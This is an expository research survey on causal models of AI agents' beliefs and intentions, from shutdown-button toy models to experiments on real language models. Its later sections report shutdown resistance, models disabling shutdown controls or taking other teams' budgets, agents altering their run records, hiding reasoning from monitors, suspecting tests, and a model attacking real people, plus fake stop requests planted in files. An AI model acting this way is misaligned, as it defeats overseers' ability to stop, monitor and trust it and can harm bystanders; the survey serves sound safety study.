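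Grounding is a weak assumption, as the coffee robot shows. Suppose the robot has tried both actions many times, with somebody pressing the button on half of its trips, and an operator now arranges a press on every trip. By the same reasoning, the robot could value leaving the button alone at up to 0.5 and blocking it at as little as 0.4, so the observer can't rule out that it will leave the button alone. The robot would need a strange belief to make that choice, such as that an arranged press stops it only if it has blocked the button, but nothing in its record contradicts this belief.

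### Weaker and stronger assumptions

Bellot and colleagues recalculate the medical example under several other assumptions. The table gives the lowest possible preference gap in favour of each treatment.

| Assumption | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| exact grounding | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| approximate grounding, with an error of up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| a goal that differs from the measured one | −0.64 | −0.82 |
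| a new population, 90% of whom have blood pressure 1 | −0.56 | −1 |
| an unspecified change in blood pressure | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the system's probability for any event may differ from the true probability by up to 0.1. Bellot and colleagues estimated these figures by sampling distributions close to the true one. The exact minimums are slightly lower, at −0.6 and −0.9.

In the third row, the system pursues its own definition of recovery, and at least 90% of the patients who recover by the measured definition also recover by the system's. If the observer knew nothing about how the two definitions were related, both figures would be −1 and the record would be useless for prediction.

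In the fourth row, the system has information about how common each blood pressure is in the new population but not about why this has changed. These bounds may be looser than necessary, so the system could be more predictable than they suggest.

In the last row, the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer then cannot rule out any decision, whatever the training data. Every patient could now have the blood pressure they didn't have before, and if so, no past record shows how any of them would respond.

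The range narrows when an observer sees the agent grounded in more environments. Suppose a change will set every patient's blood pressure and diet to new values, and a quarter of patients already have both values. An observer who sees the agent only in this environment has not seen three quarters of the cases. If the agent is also grounded in a trial that set everyone's diet to the new value, and half of the patients in that trial had the new blood pressure, only half of the cases are unseen. For each decision, the observer can use whichever environment gives the tighter bound.

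Knowing part of the agent's causal structure can help even more. If the observer knows that the coffee robot's model has no common cause of button presses and coffee deliveries, the observer can infer that an arranged press has the same effect in that model as an ordinary one. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0 and blocking it 0.9, so the robot will block it. In the medical example, Bellot and colleagues assume that blood pressure and recovery have no hidden common cause once one knows a further fact about the patient. The observer then only has to allow for how the second drug changes the number of patients for whom that fact holds, which gives tighter bounds.

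Behaviour doesn't reveal all of an agent's beliefs, even when the environment stays the same. Bellot and colleagues ask whether an agent believes its decision would have had the same result for a person from a different group, which is one definition of fairness. The difference the agent expects could always lie anywhere in a range of width 1 that includes zero, so its behaviour never shows whether it believes its decision is fair. The data do limit what the agent can believe about harm. Treatment 0 works for 40% of patients, so the agent can't believe that giving everyone treatment 1 deprives more than 40% of patients of a recovery they would have had with treatment 0.

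### One set of variables for observer and agent

All these results describe the agent's model using the observer's variables. Halpern and Piermont fix the list of variables in advance, Ellis and Thysen use the variables in the dataset, and Bellot and colleagues define grounding over a single set **V** for both the environment and the agent.

An observer can mispredict the robot that merges button shutdowns and door jams into "interruptions". An observer who records the two separately and assumes that the robot is grounded calculates a value of 0.75 for leaving the button alone and 0.65 for disabling it. The observer wrongly concludes, even with no change in the environment, that the robot won't disable the button. The robot values disabling it at 0.775, so it disables the button. It isn't grounded, because its model can't represent that disabling the button leaves only jams. Records of how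 often each event follows each decision wouldn't reveal this, since they show what happens in the world and not what the robot expects.

### Fixing an outcome to test an intention

Ward and colleagues propose a test of intention that doesn't require the observer to know the agent's utility function. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If the coffee robot blocked the button in order to stay on, it should stop blocking once it is guaranteed to stay on. If the guarantee is instead that its casing will be scratched, it should keep blocking, because it wasn't blocking the button in order to get scratched.

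Formally, let Γ(M) be the policy the agent follows in world M, and call it π. The agent *behaviourally intends* an outcome if

$$\Gamma(M) \neq \Gamma(M_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|W}}),$$

where the right-hand side is its policy when the variables in **Y**, which include the outcome, are fixed in the settings W at the values they would have under π. As in the subjective definition, **Y** and W must contain nothing unnecessary.

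Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with subjective intention if the agent chooses an optimal policy after every intervention and departs from the alternative policy only for a strictly higher utility. The proof relies on the fact that guaranteeing the results of a policy doesn't change what that policy yields. If an optimal robot stops blocking once it is sure to stay on, leaving the button alone must have become at least as good as blocking, which is the inequality that defines subjective intention.

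The second condition deals with ties. If blocking the button carried no penalty, a robot that was guaranteed to stay on would get 1 whether or not it blocked. It might then keep blocking, and the test would miss its intention to stay on.

The optimality condition excludes agents with false beliefs. The robot described earlier blocks a dead button because it thinks the button works. The robot would stay on anyway, so if an observer guarantees this without telling it, it keeps blocking the button. The test therefore misses the robot's intention to avoid shutdown. If the observer tells the robot about the guarantee and the robot believes it, the robot stops blocking the button and the test detects the intention.

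### The CoinRun agents and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues apply the test to the CoinRun agents. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent, they in effect guaranteed that it would get the coin. The agent trained on the normal levels still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. The agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end, so by this test it intended to get the coin. A complete test would also guarantee the coin in combination with other outcomes, in case the first agent wanted several things at once, but Ward and colleagues say this is infeasible in practice.

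Ward and colleagues also tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4 by adding sentences to its prompts. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin if the user wasn't allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

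In another dialogue, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it began hinting at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued if the user had mentioned an apple. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first and then "banana".

These are early demonstrations based on single dialogues. A language model's answer can change for many reasons when its prompt changes, and Ward and colleagues count any change in meaning as a change of policy. The apple version makes the banana result more convincing because it shows that mentioning a fruit isn't enough to stop the hints, but the heart attack dialogue has no comparable control.

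### A different model or a different goal

In one puzzling dialogue, a user asked GPT-4 to translate into English a passage that contained instructions for making something dangerous, and it did. When the user repeated the request but named the dangerous thing and said they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Guaranteeing that the user had the knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, so a simple application of the test implies that GPT-4 had originally intended to give the user that knowledge.

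Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the passage was about until the user named it, just as Louis didn't recognize the pedestrian as his uncle. In that case its causal model changed, and it didn't intend its first answer to teach the user anything dangerous. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have known all along, and the name may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case its goal changed, and it may have intended its first answer to teach the user.

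The dialogue can't settle this. Suppose GPT-4 translates a text if the benefit, set at 1, exceeds p × h, where p is the probability it assigns to the text being dangerous and h is the weight it gives to the harm.

| | Before the name | After the name |
|---|---|---|
| the model changes | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, translates | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, refuses |
| the goal changes | 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.5, translates | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, refuses |

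Also, the user's added sentence both named the content and guaranteed an outcome. One could separate these with a prompt in which the user names the content without claiming to know it already. If GPT-4 still refused, the name alone would be enough to explain the refusal, and the dialogue would not be evidence that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user anything.

To tell whether an agent's model or its goal has changed, we need to see choices that depend on p but not on h. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that an agent's behaviour can reveal its world model if we know its utility. For example, we could give GPT-4 the same reward for correctly identifying the subject of the passage, whatever the subject was. Even this isn't conclusive, because the question might prompt GPT-4 to notice something it had overlooked while translating.

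One could also ask an agent what it believes. Bellot and colleagues leave this out of their analysis because what a system says may not match what it does. The form of the question also seems to matter, at least for people. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants' stated probabilities predicted their choices well, but the causal graphs they drew predicted neither the choices nor the probabilities.

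*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tries a similar approach with language models. It infers a model's beliefs from its answers to questions about probabilities, then uses those beliefs to predict decisions that weren't used to infer them. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models, whose decisions may not follow from any consistent set of beliefs.

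## What experiments show about the models that trained systems learn

A driving program trained on recordings of a human driver can predict the driver's next action almost perfectly and still be unable to drive. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A program whose input includes the dashboard learns to brake only when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking and not a reason for it.

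Suppose the driver repeatedly brakes for 20 frames of video and then drives for 180 frames without braking. In each frame, the light shows whether the driver braked in the previous frame. In each 200-frame cycle, the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends, and right in the other 198. The rule is 99% accurate, but a car that follows it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

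De Haan and colleagues say that a sign of the problem is a program driving worse when it has extra information. To fix it, they learn a separate policy for each possible set of causes of the driver's actions, then find the right one by asking the driver or by trying the policies on the road.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes the diagnosis and attributes the crash to feedback. The program's own actions determine what it sees next, so it soon meets situations that the recordings don't cover. Both accounts predict the crash, but they differ about whether the program is mistaken about causes. The program only copies actions and never has to predict what braking will do. Its rule shows which input it responds to, but a program that correctly represented the light as an effect of braking could follow the same rule.

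This failure still occurs, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". The paper lists driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and robots that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Each case has needed either its own fix or the general but burdensome remedy of consulting the expert throughout training.

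### Othello boards, taxi routes and orbits

Researchers have also looked for a model of the world in networks trained to predict sequences. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues studied a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The network was never shown a board, but the researchers could read the position of the discs from its internal activity, and editing that activity changed the moves it predicted. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then found that the network represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Someone who wanted to know a disc's color would have to combine the network's variable with whose turn it is.

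In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the turns taken in taxi rides through Manhattan. Given a start and a destination, the networks found valid routes and usually the shortest one. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' outputs looked little like the real one.

A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network that accurately predicted the paths of planets. They then gave it a small amount of data about the forces on the planets and looked at how it extrapolated. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, its predictions should have followed Newton's law of gravity, but the formula that best fitted them made no physical sense. This failure doesn't matter for predicting where a planet will be tomorrow, but it does for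 predicting what would happen if the planet's mass doubled, which is a question about an intervention.

### The map inside the taxi network

Two years after the taxi experiment, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the inside of one of the networks and found a good map of the city (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026). This network had trained on random walks through the city, and 99% of its turns were legal. For 99.6% of intersections, Beckmann and colleagues could tell from the network's internal activity whether the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. They could also recover which intersection comes next for 89% of legal turns.

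To test whether the network uses this map, the researchers edited its internal activity to move the taxi's encoded position to a different intersection next to the goal. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the turn that would have been right from the new position. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it did so in 8% of trials with randomly chosen intersections.

The network's bad routes came from errors in its representation of the taxi's position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its internal activity, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can become stronger and lead the network to choose a turn that doesn't exist where the taxi actually is. The signal for the true position became especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves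 from its goal, which was true of 0.1% of positions in training and 5.4% in the test. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct intersection, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

The 2024 conclusion still seems right for the networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections in these networks. When something forced the taxi off its route, these networks reached the destination on 0.0% and 0.2% of rides, compared with 63% for the random-walk network. The network trained on nearly shortest routes had the same size and training time as the random-walk network, so the data probably explain the difference. The networks trained only on good routes learned roughly which direction the goal was in, but not much of the map. This is expected, because optimal behaviour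 at a single task is compatible with very many environments.

The random-walk network also has similar representations for intersections with the same legal turns. Early in training, it distinguished these groups of intersections before it distinguished individual ones. If it mistakes one intersection for another in the same group, its next turn will still be legal, but the rest of the route can go wrong. By analogy, a robot might at first represent button shutdowns and door jams alike because it can do nothing during either, but nobody has tested this with a shutdown button.

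The taxi network is small by current standards, and its world has a fixed set of places and no randomness. Beckmann and colleagues also didn't examine the orbit network, so it could conceivably contain a better model than its extrapolations suggest. They cite a 2026 finding by Lepori and colleagues that language models can learn a representation from their prompt and then fail to use it. So a designer who finds the right variable inside a system still has to check that it affects the system's behavior.

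### Shutdown and unfinished maths problems

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models avoided the shutdown and carried on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the rates of avoidance for the three most capable of the thirteen models tested. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda describe a similar experiment they ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

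| What the instructions said about shutdown | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 88–95% | 88–95% | 88–95% | 93% |
| allow it | 0% | 2% | 72% | 16% |
| it comes before everything else | – | – | 2% | 0% |

The first three columns show how often a model successfully resisted shutdown. The Gemini column counts anything other than immediate compliance, including looking around first, so its figures are not comparable with the others. The two teams also worded their instructions differently. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clearer instructions and found them less effective than their own.

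Gemini still complied every time when Rajamanoharan and Nanda added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. It also complied every time under the original instructions if the shutdown came after it had finished the maths. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did the same in both cases. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models resisted shutdown because nobody had told them clearly whether the maths or the shutdown took priority.

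Each explanation of the resistance implies a different diagram of the model's beliefs and goals. If the model valued its own survival, an arrow would run directly from shutdown to utility. It should have resisted hardest when it faced being wiped, and also resisted after finishing the maths. The results count against this, although Rajamanoharan and Nanda say the results don't rule out a mild preference for survival.

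If shutdown mattered only because it interrupted the maths, the path would run from the decision through shutdown and the answers to utility. That would explain why the resistance disappeared when the maths was already finished. The title of Palisade's paper, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, points to the same path. The explanation based on unclear instructions also needs this path, because the two instructions conflict only for a model that represents shutdown as preventing it from finishing. Under that explanation, the model represented the conflict but not how much its user cared about each instruction.

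A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argues that the model may still recognize that avoiding shutdown is useful but give more weight to an explicit order. The coffee robot likewise left its button alone when the penalty was 0.6, although it still had an instrumental control incentive on shutdown. Perfect compliance under clear instructions therefore shows that the instructions outweighed any such incentive, but doesn't rule one out. A co-author of the post replies that the results are evidence only of a narrow incentive to avoid a shutdown that would stop the model's current task, not of a general tendency to preserve itself.

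Gemini may also not have believed that the shutdown was real. In 33% of the runs in which it did not comply immediately, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. When the researchers told it to allow shutdown, it failed less often, but its reasoning raised this possibility in 89% of the remaining failures. In a world model where the message is part of the challenge, getting past it is a step in solving the puzzle, and the variable that the designer calls "shutdown" might not mean that anything gets switched off.

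Thorstad doubts that Palisade's results show much about serious risks, since they come from one task with nothing harmful at stake, and the resistance that remained after rewording came mostly from Grok 4. These are good reasons not to generalize from the rates, but they don't help decide between the diagrams, because every diagram predicts some resistance on this task.

### Stop requests in ordinary work

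The 2026 tests use more ordinary tasks. *ShutdownMod* inserts a stop request into a record of software work and asks an agent to respond. The agent can check a signature to see whether its operator sent the request. Across seven models and 63,000 tests, agents failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any single model, 11.7% on the second set.

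On that second set, removing the signature check raised Qwen's rate to 47.5% and Anthropic's Fable 5's rate from zero to 23%. The researchers also hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely disobeyed a real request, stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, while Qwen stopped for none.

Without a signature, an agent has to treat an operator's order and a stranger's text as the same kind of event, much like the robot that merged button shutdowns and door jams into "interruption". Whichever response the agent chooses will be wrong for one of the two. Researchers who test an agent without signatures could mistake its caution about strangers for resistance to shutdown.

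Doubt about the sender can't explain every failure to comply. In the developer sessions, 61% of the responses that failed to comply came after the agent had checked the signature and learned that it was genuine. Some agents cited unfinished work, and others misread the request. Kimi K3, for example, treated an order to stop as a deadline. After receiving a message that its budget was nearly used up and that it had to stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On the first set of tasks, about half of the responses that failed to comply gave no reason, and a stated reason isn't always the real one.

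*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests for a causal path more directly, by removing it. The study gave ten models seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as disabling the controls that would shut down a machine or taking another team's budget. In two versions, the instructions permitted the shortcut, but it helped to complete the task in only one of them. The models used the shortcut in about 8% of runs when it helped and 0.5% when it didn't, which suggests that they used it because it helped to complete the task.

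The models took shortcuts in 5.1% of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the shortcuts. When the instructions forbade the shortcut, blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 2% to 18%, while describing the task as critical made no difference. In most of the cases, the model had opened the relevant policy before breaking it, so lack of access to the rule usually wasn't the problem.

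In another 2026 study, Yujin Potter and colleagues found that models acted to preserve other models (reported in Fortune, 2026), which is harder to explain by unfinished tasks. The researchers suggest that the models may have picked up a general aversion to harming other agents, perhaps from human writing. If so, a diagram that includes only the model's own shutdown would miss the incentive to protect other models. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that tests of this kind often put models under specialised pressure, which makes it harder to say how they would act in ordinary work.

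### Graders and monitors

A system that represents its grader separately from its task could aim to satisfy the grader or to do the task. The clearest evidence that current models make this distinction is what they write. In *Instrumental Choices*, a Gemini model whose official procedure was blocked reasoned: "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests of recent models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. The report also describes OpenAI's finding that agents write down much less of their reasoning once they learn that they are being monitored. OpenAI's agents had also tried to alter the records of their own runs.

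Behaviour also provides some evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, reports that it accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking task, and that the model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach the systems running the evaluation. An agent with a single variable for "solving the task and passing the test" would have had little reason to try to reach those systems.

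This shows that the model could tell the task from the machinery around it, but it doesn't show which of them the model cared about. The example of the robot that could put an empty cup on its sensor shows why. When coffee is available, the robot cheats only if the weight it gives the sensor reading, w, is above 0.95. When there is no coffee, the empty cup is worth w − 0.05 and doing nothing is worth 0, so the robot cheats if w is above 0.05. A model can therefore cheat on an impossible task even if it cares only slightly about the score. To find out whether a model prefers the score to the result, an experiment would have to let it choose between them.

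### Suspicion of being tested

Models now often consider that their whole situation may be a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This matters for the same reason it did in the evaluation game, where an AI misjudged what the test rewarded and the evaluator used the wrong diagram to predict its behaviour.

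The figure measures how often the model raised the possibility, not how strongly it believed it or what it did as a result. It also doesn't show that the model can recognize a test. If a model suspected a test in 96% of tests and 90% of real jobs, we could infer almost nothing from its suspicion about which one it was in. Evidence from other models suggests this is a real concern. In *ShutdownMod*, two language models estimated the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation, and their estimates for transcripts of real use averaged 0.81.

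Anthropic has looked for the same suspicion inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scored how far the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to something the model did. The judge found a link to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Such a link is a stronger finding than a mention of a test, but cheema points out that Anthropic doesn't say whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The 43% and the 96% come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure how often suspicion has no effect.

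Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found a much lower figure, with clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts. The model took no shortcut in ten of those 11. They used different models and realistic tasks, and they couldn't read reasoning that the companies had encrypted, so the low figure may partly reflect suspicion that the models didn't express or that the researchers couldn't see.

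Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how a model reaches its answer. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on UK AISI's tests, finds that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than expected. A model can also tell its users something different from its written reasoning. In AISI's sabotage tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than the earlier Opus 4.6 to give outputs that were misleading when compared with its reasoning.

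### A real attack on people the model called simulated

In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid arguments for this. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

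If the written reasoning reflects the model's beliefs, its diagram has no path from the attack to harm to real people, much as Louis's diagram had no path from the pedestrian's death to his uncle's. Better evidence that the people were real should then have stopped the model from attacking. If its answer to the direct question reflects its beliefs, the diagram did include that path but the harm carried too little weight in its decision, so correcting its beliefs would not change its behavior.

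The attacks in situations that the model described as harmful favour the second explanation. They don't prove it, because the question may prompt the model to notice something it had overlooked, as with GPT-4's translation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that nobody is real. The model's words and actions fit different diagrams, so deciding between them would take evidence about which variables were active inside the model when it chose to attack.

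## Finding the designer's variables inside the agent's model

Looking inside a model helps only if researchers can tell what its internal activity represents. A designer who wants a robot to respect its shutdown button draws a node called "button", but that name exists only in the designer's graph. To penalise plans that disable the button, or to check whether the robot knows what the button does, the designer must find its counterpart in the robot's ontology, the set of variables the robot uses to describe the world. The button may correspond to one variable, a combination of many, or none.

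### Goals that outlive their ontology

A designer could avoid this search by writing the agent's ontology by hand and using it to define the agent's goal, but a capable agent will probably replace that ontology with a better one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designer defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its new model may not mention atoms at all, in which case its utility function has nothing to apply to.

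If an agent's goal depends only on its own observations, such as the numbers arriving on a reward channel, the goal doesn't have to be redefined when the agent's ontology changes, because the observations stay the same. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the world, and the reward is only a proxy for it that the agent may manipulate.

He proposes translating the old goal instead. Let φ(t | s) be the probability that state s in the new ontology corresponds to state t in the old one. The new utility function is then

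$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(t).$$

To find φ, a program also looks for a mapping in the other direction and adjusts both until each ontology can simulate the other. If the program translates a state into the other ontology, applies an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as if it had applied the action in the original ontology. The two ontologies should also predict nearly the same observations.

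De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best mapping the program found matches each new end with the corresponding old end, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divides the new middle place about equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, as one would hope.

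If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third place, the same mapping would give the new fourth place a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. These utilities are a reasonable guess, but we can't confirm from the two models that the designer would agree.

Translation also can't add a distinction that the old goal lacked. The robot that treats button shutdowns and door jams as a single variable, "interruption", values that variable at 0.5. If it later learns to tell them apart and translates its old values, both new variables correspond to "interruption", so both get 0.5, even though the designer wanted 1 for a button shutdown and 0 for a jam.

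De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. The method also needs a full list of the states in both ontologies, and a trained network doesn't provide one.

### Training a network to report what it knows

Another approach is to ask the system about the designer's variables. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, examines this idea using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out the plan whose predicted video people would rate best. Some plans produce a good video by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. The system must have taken the tampering into account to predict the video correctly, so in some sense it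 knows what happened.

Finding the designer's variables can be difficult because the agent may reason with a different network of variables. The designer might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The agent might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Translation is easy in this case, since one can find the point that contains the diamond and see which of the designer's values it matches.

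Christiano and colleagues consider training a "reporter", an extra part of the network that reads the system's internal activity and answers people's questions. People can supply correct answers only when they understand what happened, so training covers only those cases. A reporter could fit the training answers in at least two ways. It could convert the system's variables into the person's (a direct translator), or it could predict what a person would believe after watching the video (a human simulator).

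| What happened | Training answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | yes | yes | yes |
| an obvious theft | no | no | no |
| a theft that nobody could detect from the video | none | no | yes |

If people make mistakes in their training answers, the human simulator fits those answers better, because it reproduces the mistakes. The designer who enters the coffee robot's reward by hand has the same problem.

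Better training answers would help up to a point. The person who operates the vault could try to fool the others and then supply the true answers, which would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of would still pass. AI assistants could teach people more science to help them understand more tricks. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than any process people can follow, so the system could still have learned tricks that nobody understands.

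The last proposal of this kind from Christiano and colleagues is to search for the change to people's own model that would let them predict the videos best. But the resulting model might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and people who adopted it would then no longer know how to answer the original question. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of matching such a model to a human one ontology identification.

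Later proposals had a similar problem. Several tried to detect a human simulator by its usefulness for predicting people's answers. In *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center replies that a reporter could contain a human simulator in a scrambled form that doesn't help predict those answers, so failing to find one wouldn't show that the reporter was honest.

The problem can arise even when the system doesn't want to deceive anyone. The talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* raises it for a system that only predicts and has no preferences about the world. Asking such a system about a variable requires first training it on examples of that variable, and many of the variables people care about can't be observed directly.

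Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case, and reject a training method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. They therefore show that honest reporting isn't guaranteed, but not that a trained reporter would usually be dishonest. They think it's plausible that the most natural way for the reporter to answer is to translate what the system already knows, though how natural this is depends on how closely the system's variables match people's.

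### Why different agents might share concepts

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the designer's variables will often match the agent's concepts well. According to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, only a small amount of the information about most systems is relevant far away from those systems, and this information corresponds to the concepts people use. If so, many kinds of mind would learn roughly the same concepts.

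In *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the connection between $X_1$ and $X_2$ with their own hidden, or latent, variables. The paper proves that Alice's latent variable Λ is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if Λ satisfies two conditions.

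- **Mediation:** once one knows Λ, neither observable carries any further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** one can work out Λ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an approximate example. Either of two well-separated portions of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one portion provides almost no information about the other.

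The proof starts from the fact that Bob's variables must carry all the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share. Each observable reveals Λ by itself, so Λ is part of that shared information, and Bob's variables must determine it. Conversely, Bob can use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent variable. Alice's variable can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if each observable reveals it by itself.

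Suppose the coffee robot keeps a wheel log and a delivery record. The wheels stop early exactly when something interrupts the trip, and the coffee arrives exactly when nothing does. If the other details of the two records are unrelated, "interruption" is a natural latent. Any agent that predicts both records and explains why they agree must have variables that determine whether there was an interruption. But neither record shows whether somebody pressed the button or the door jammed, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot distinguishes these events.

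To get a guarantee about the button, the designer needs two observations that each reveal a press, such as a camera above the button and a light that comes on when somebody presses the button. "Press" is then a natural latent for the camera and the light, provided that nothing else connects them. The guarantee applies only if the robot predicts both.

The theorem still holds approximately when the observations contain errors. If knowing either observable leaves at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about Λ, and the mediation condition fails by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits, then knowing Bob's variables leaves at most

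$$\varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

bits of uncertainty about Λ. Wentworth and Lorell work out a similar case with a coin that could have any bias. Somebody tosses it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same again. The two batches nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair, so knowing one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the other. The coin's bias therefore determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

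The same bound can be very weak for a shutdown button. Suppose somebody presses it on half of trips, and the camera and the light are each wrong one time in ten, independently of each other. Either one leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the press, so the bound is 0.94 bits, only slightly less than the 1 bit of uncertainty a robot would have if it knew nothing about the press. Using many cameras and lights would reduce the error, but rare presses are harder to deal with. If somebody presses the button once in a thousand trips, the total uncertainty is only 0.011 bits, so even a bound as tight as the coin's would allow the robot to have no idea that presses happen.

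Even an exact guarantee ensures only that the designer's variables are some function of the robot's. For example, Bob may use the raw camera image as his latent variable. The image determines whether somebody pressed the button, but extracting that fact from it could be hard.

### Evidence for and against shared concepts

Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things that words could refer to. They also cite human-interpretable structure inside neural networks, the success of merging networks, and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues which suggests that modern networks largely converge on common representations. The baby example is the weakest evidence about machines, because babies have the same kind of brain and senses as the adults who teach them. Merging is also weaker evidence than it seems,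 because people often merge models that began as copies of the same one, so evidence from separately trained networks counts for more.

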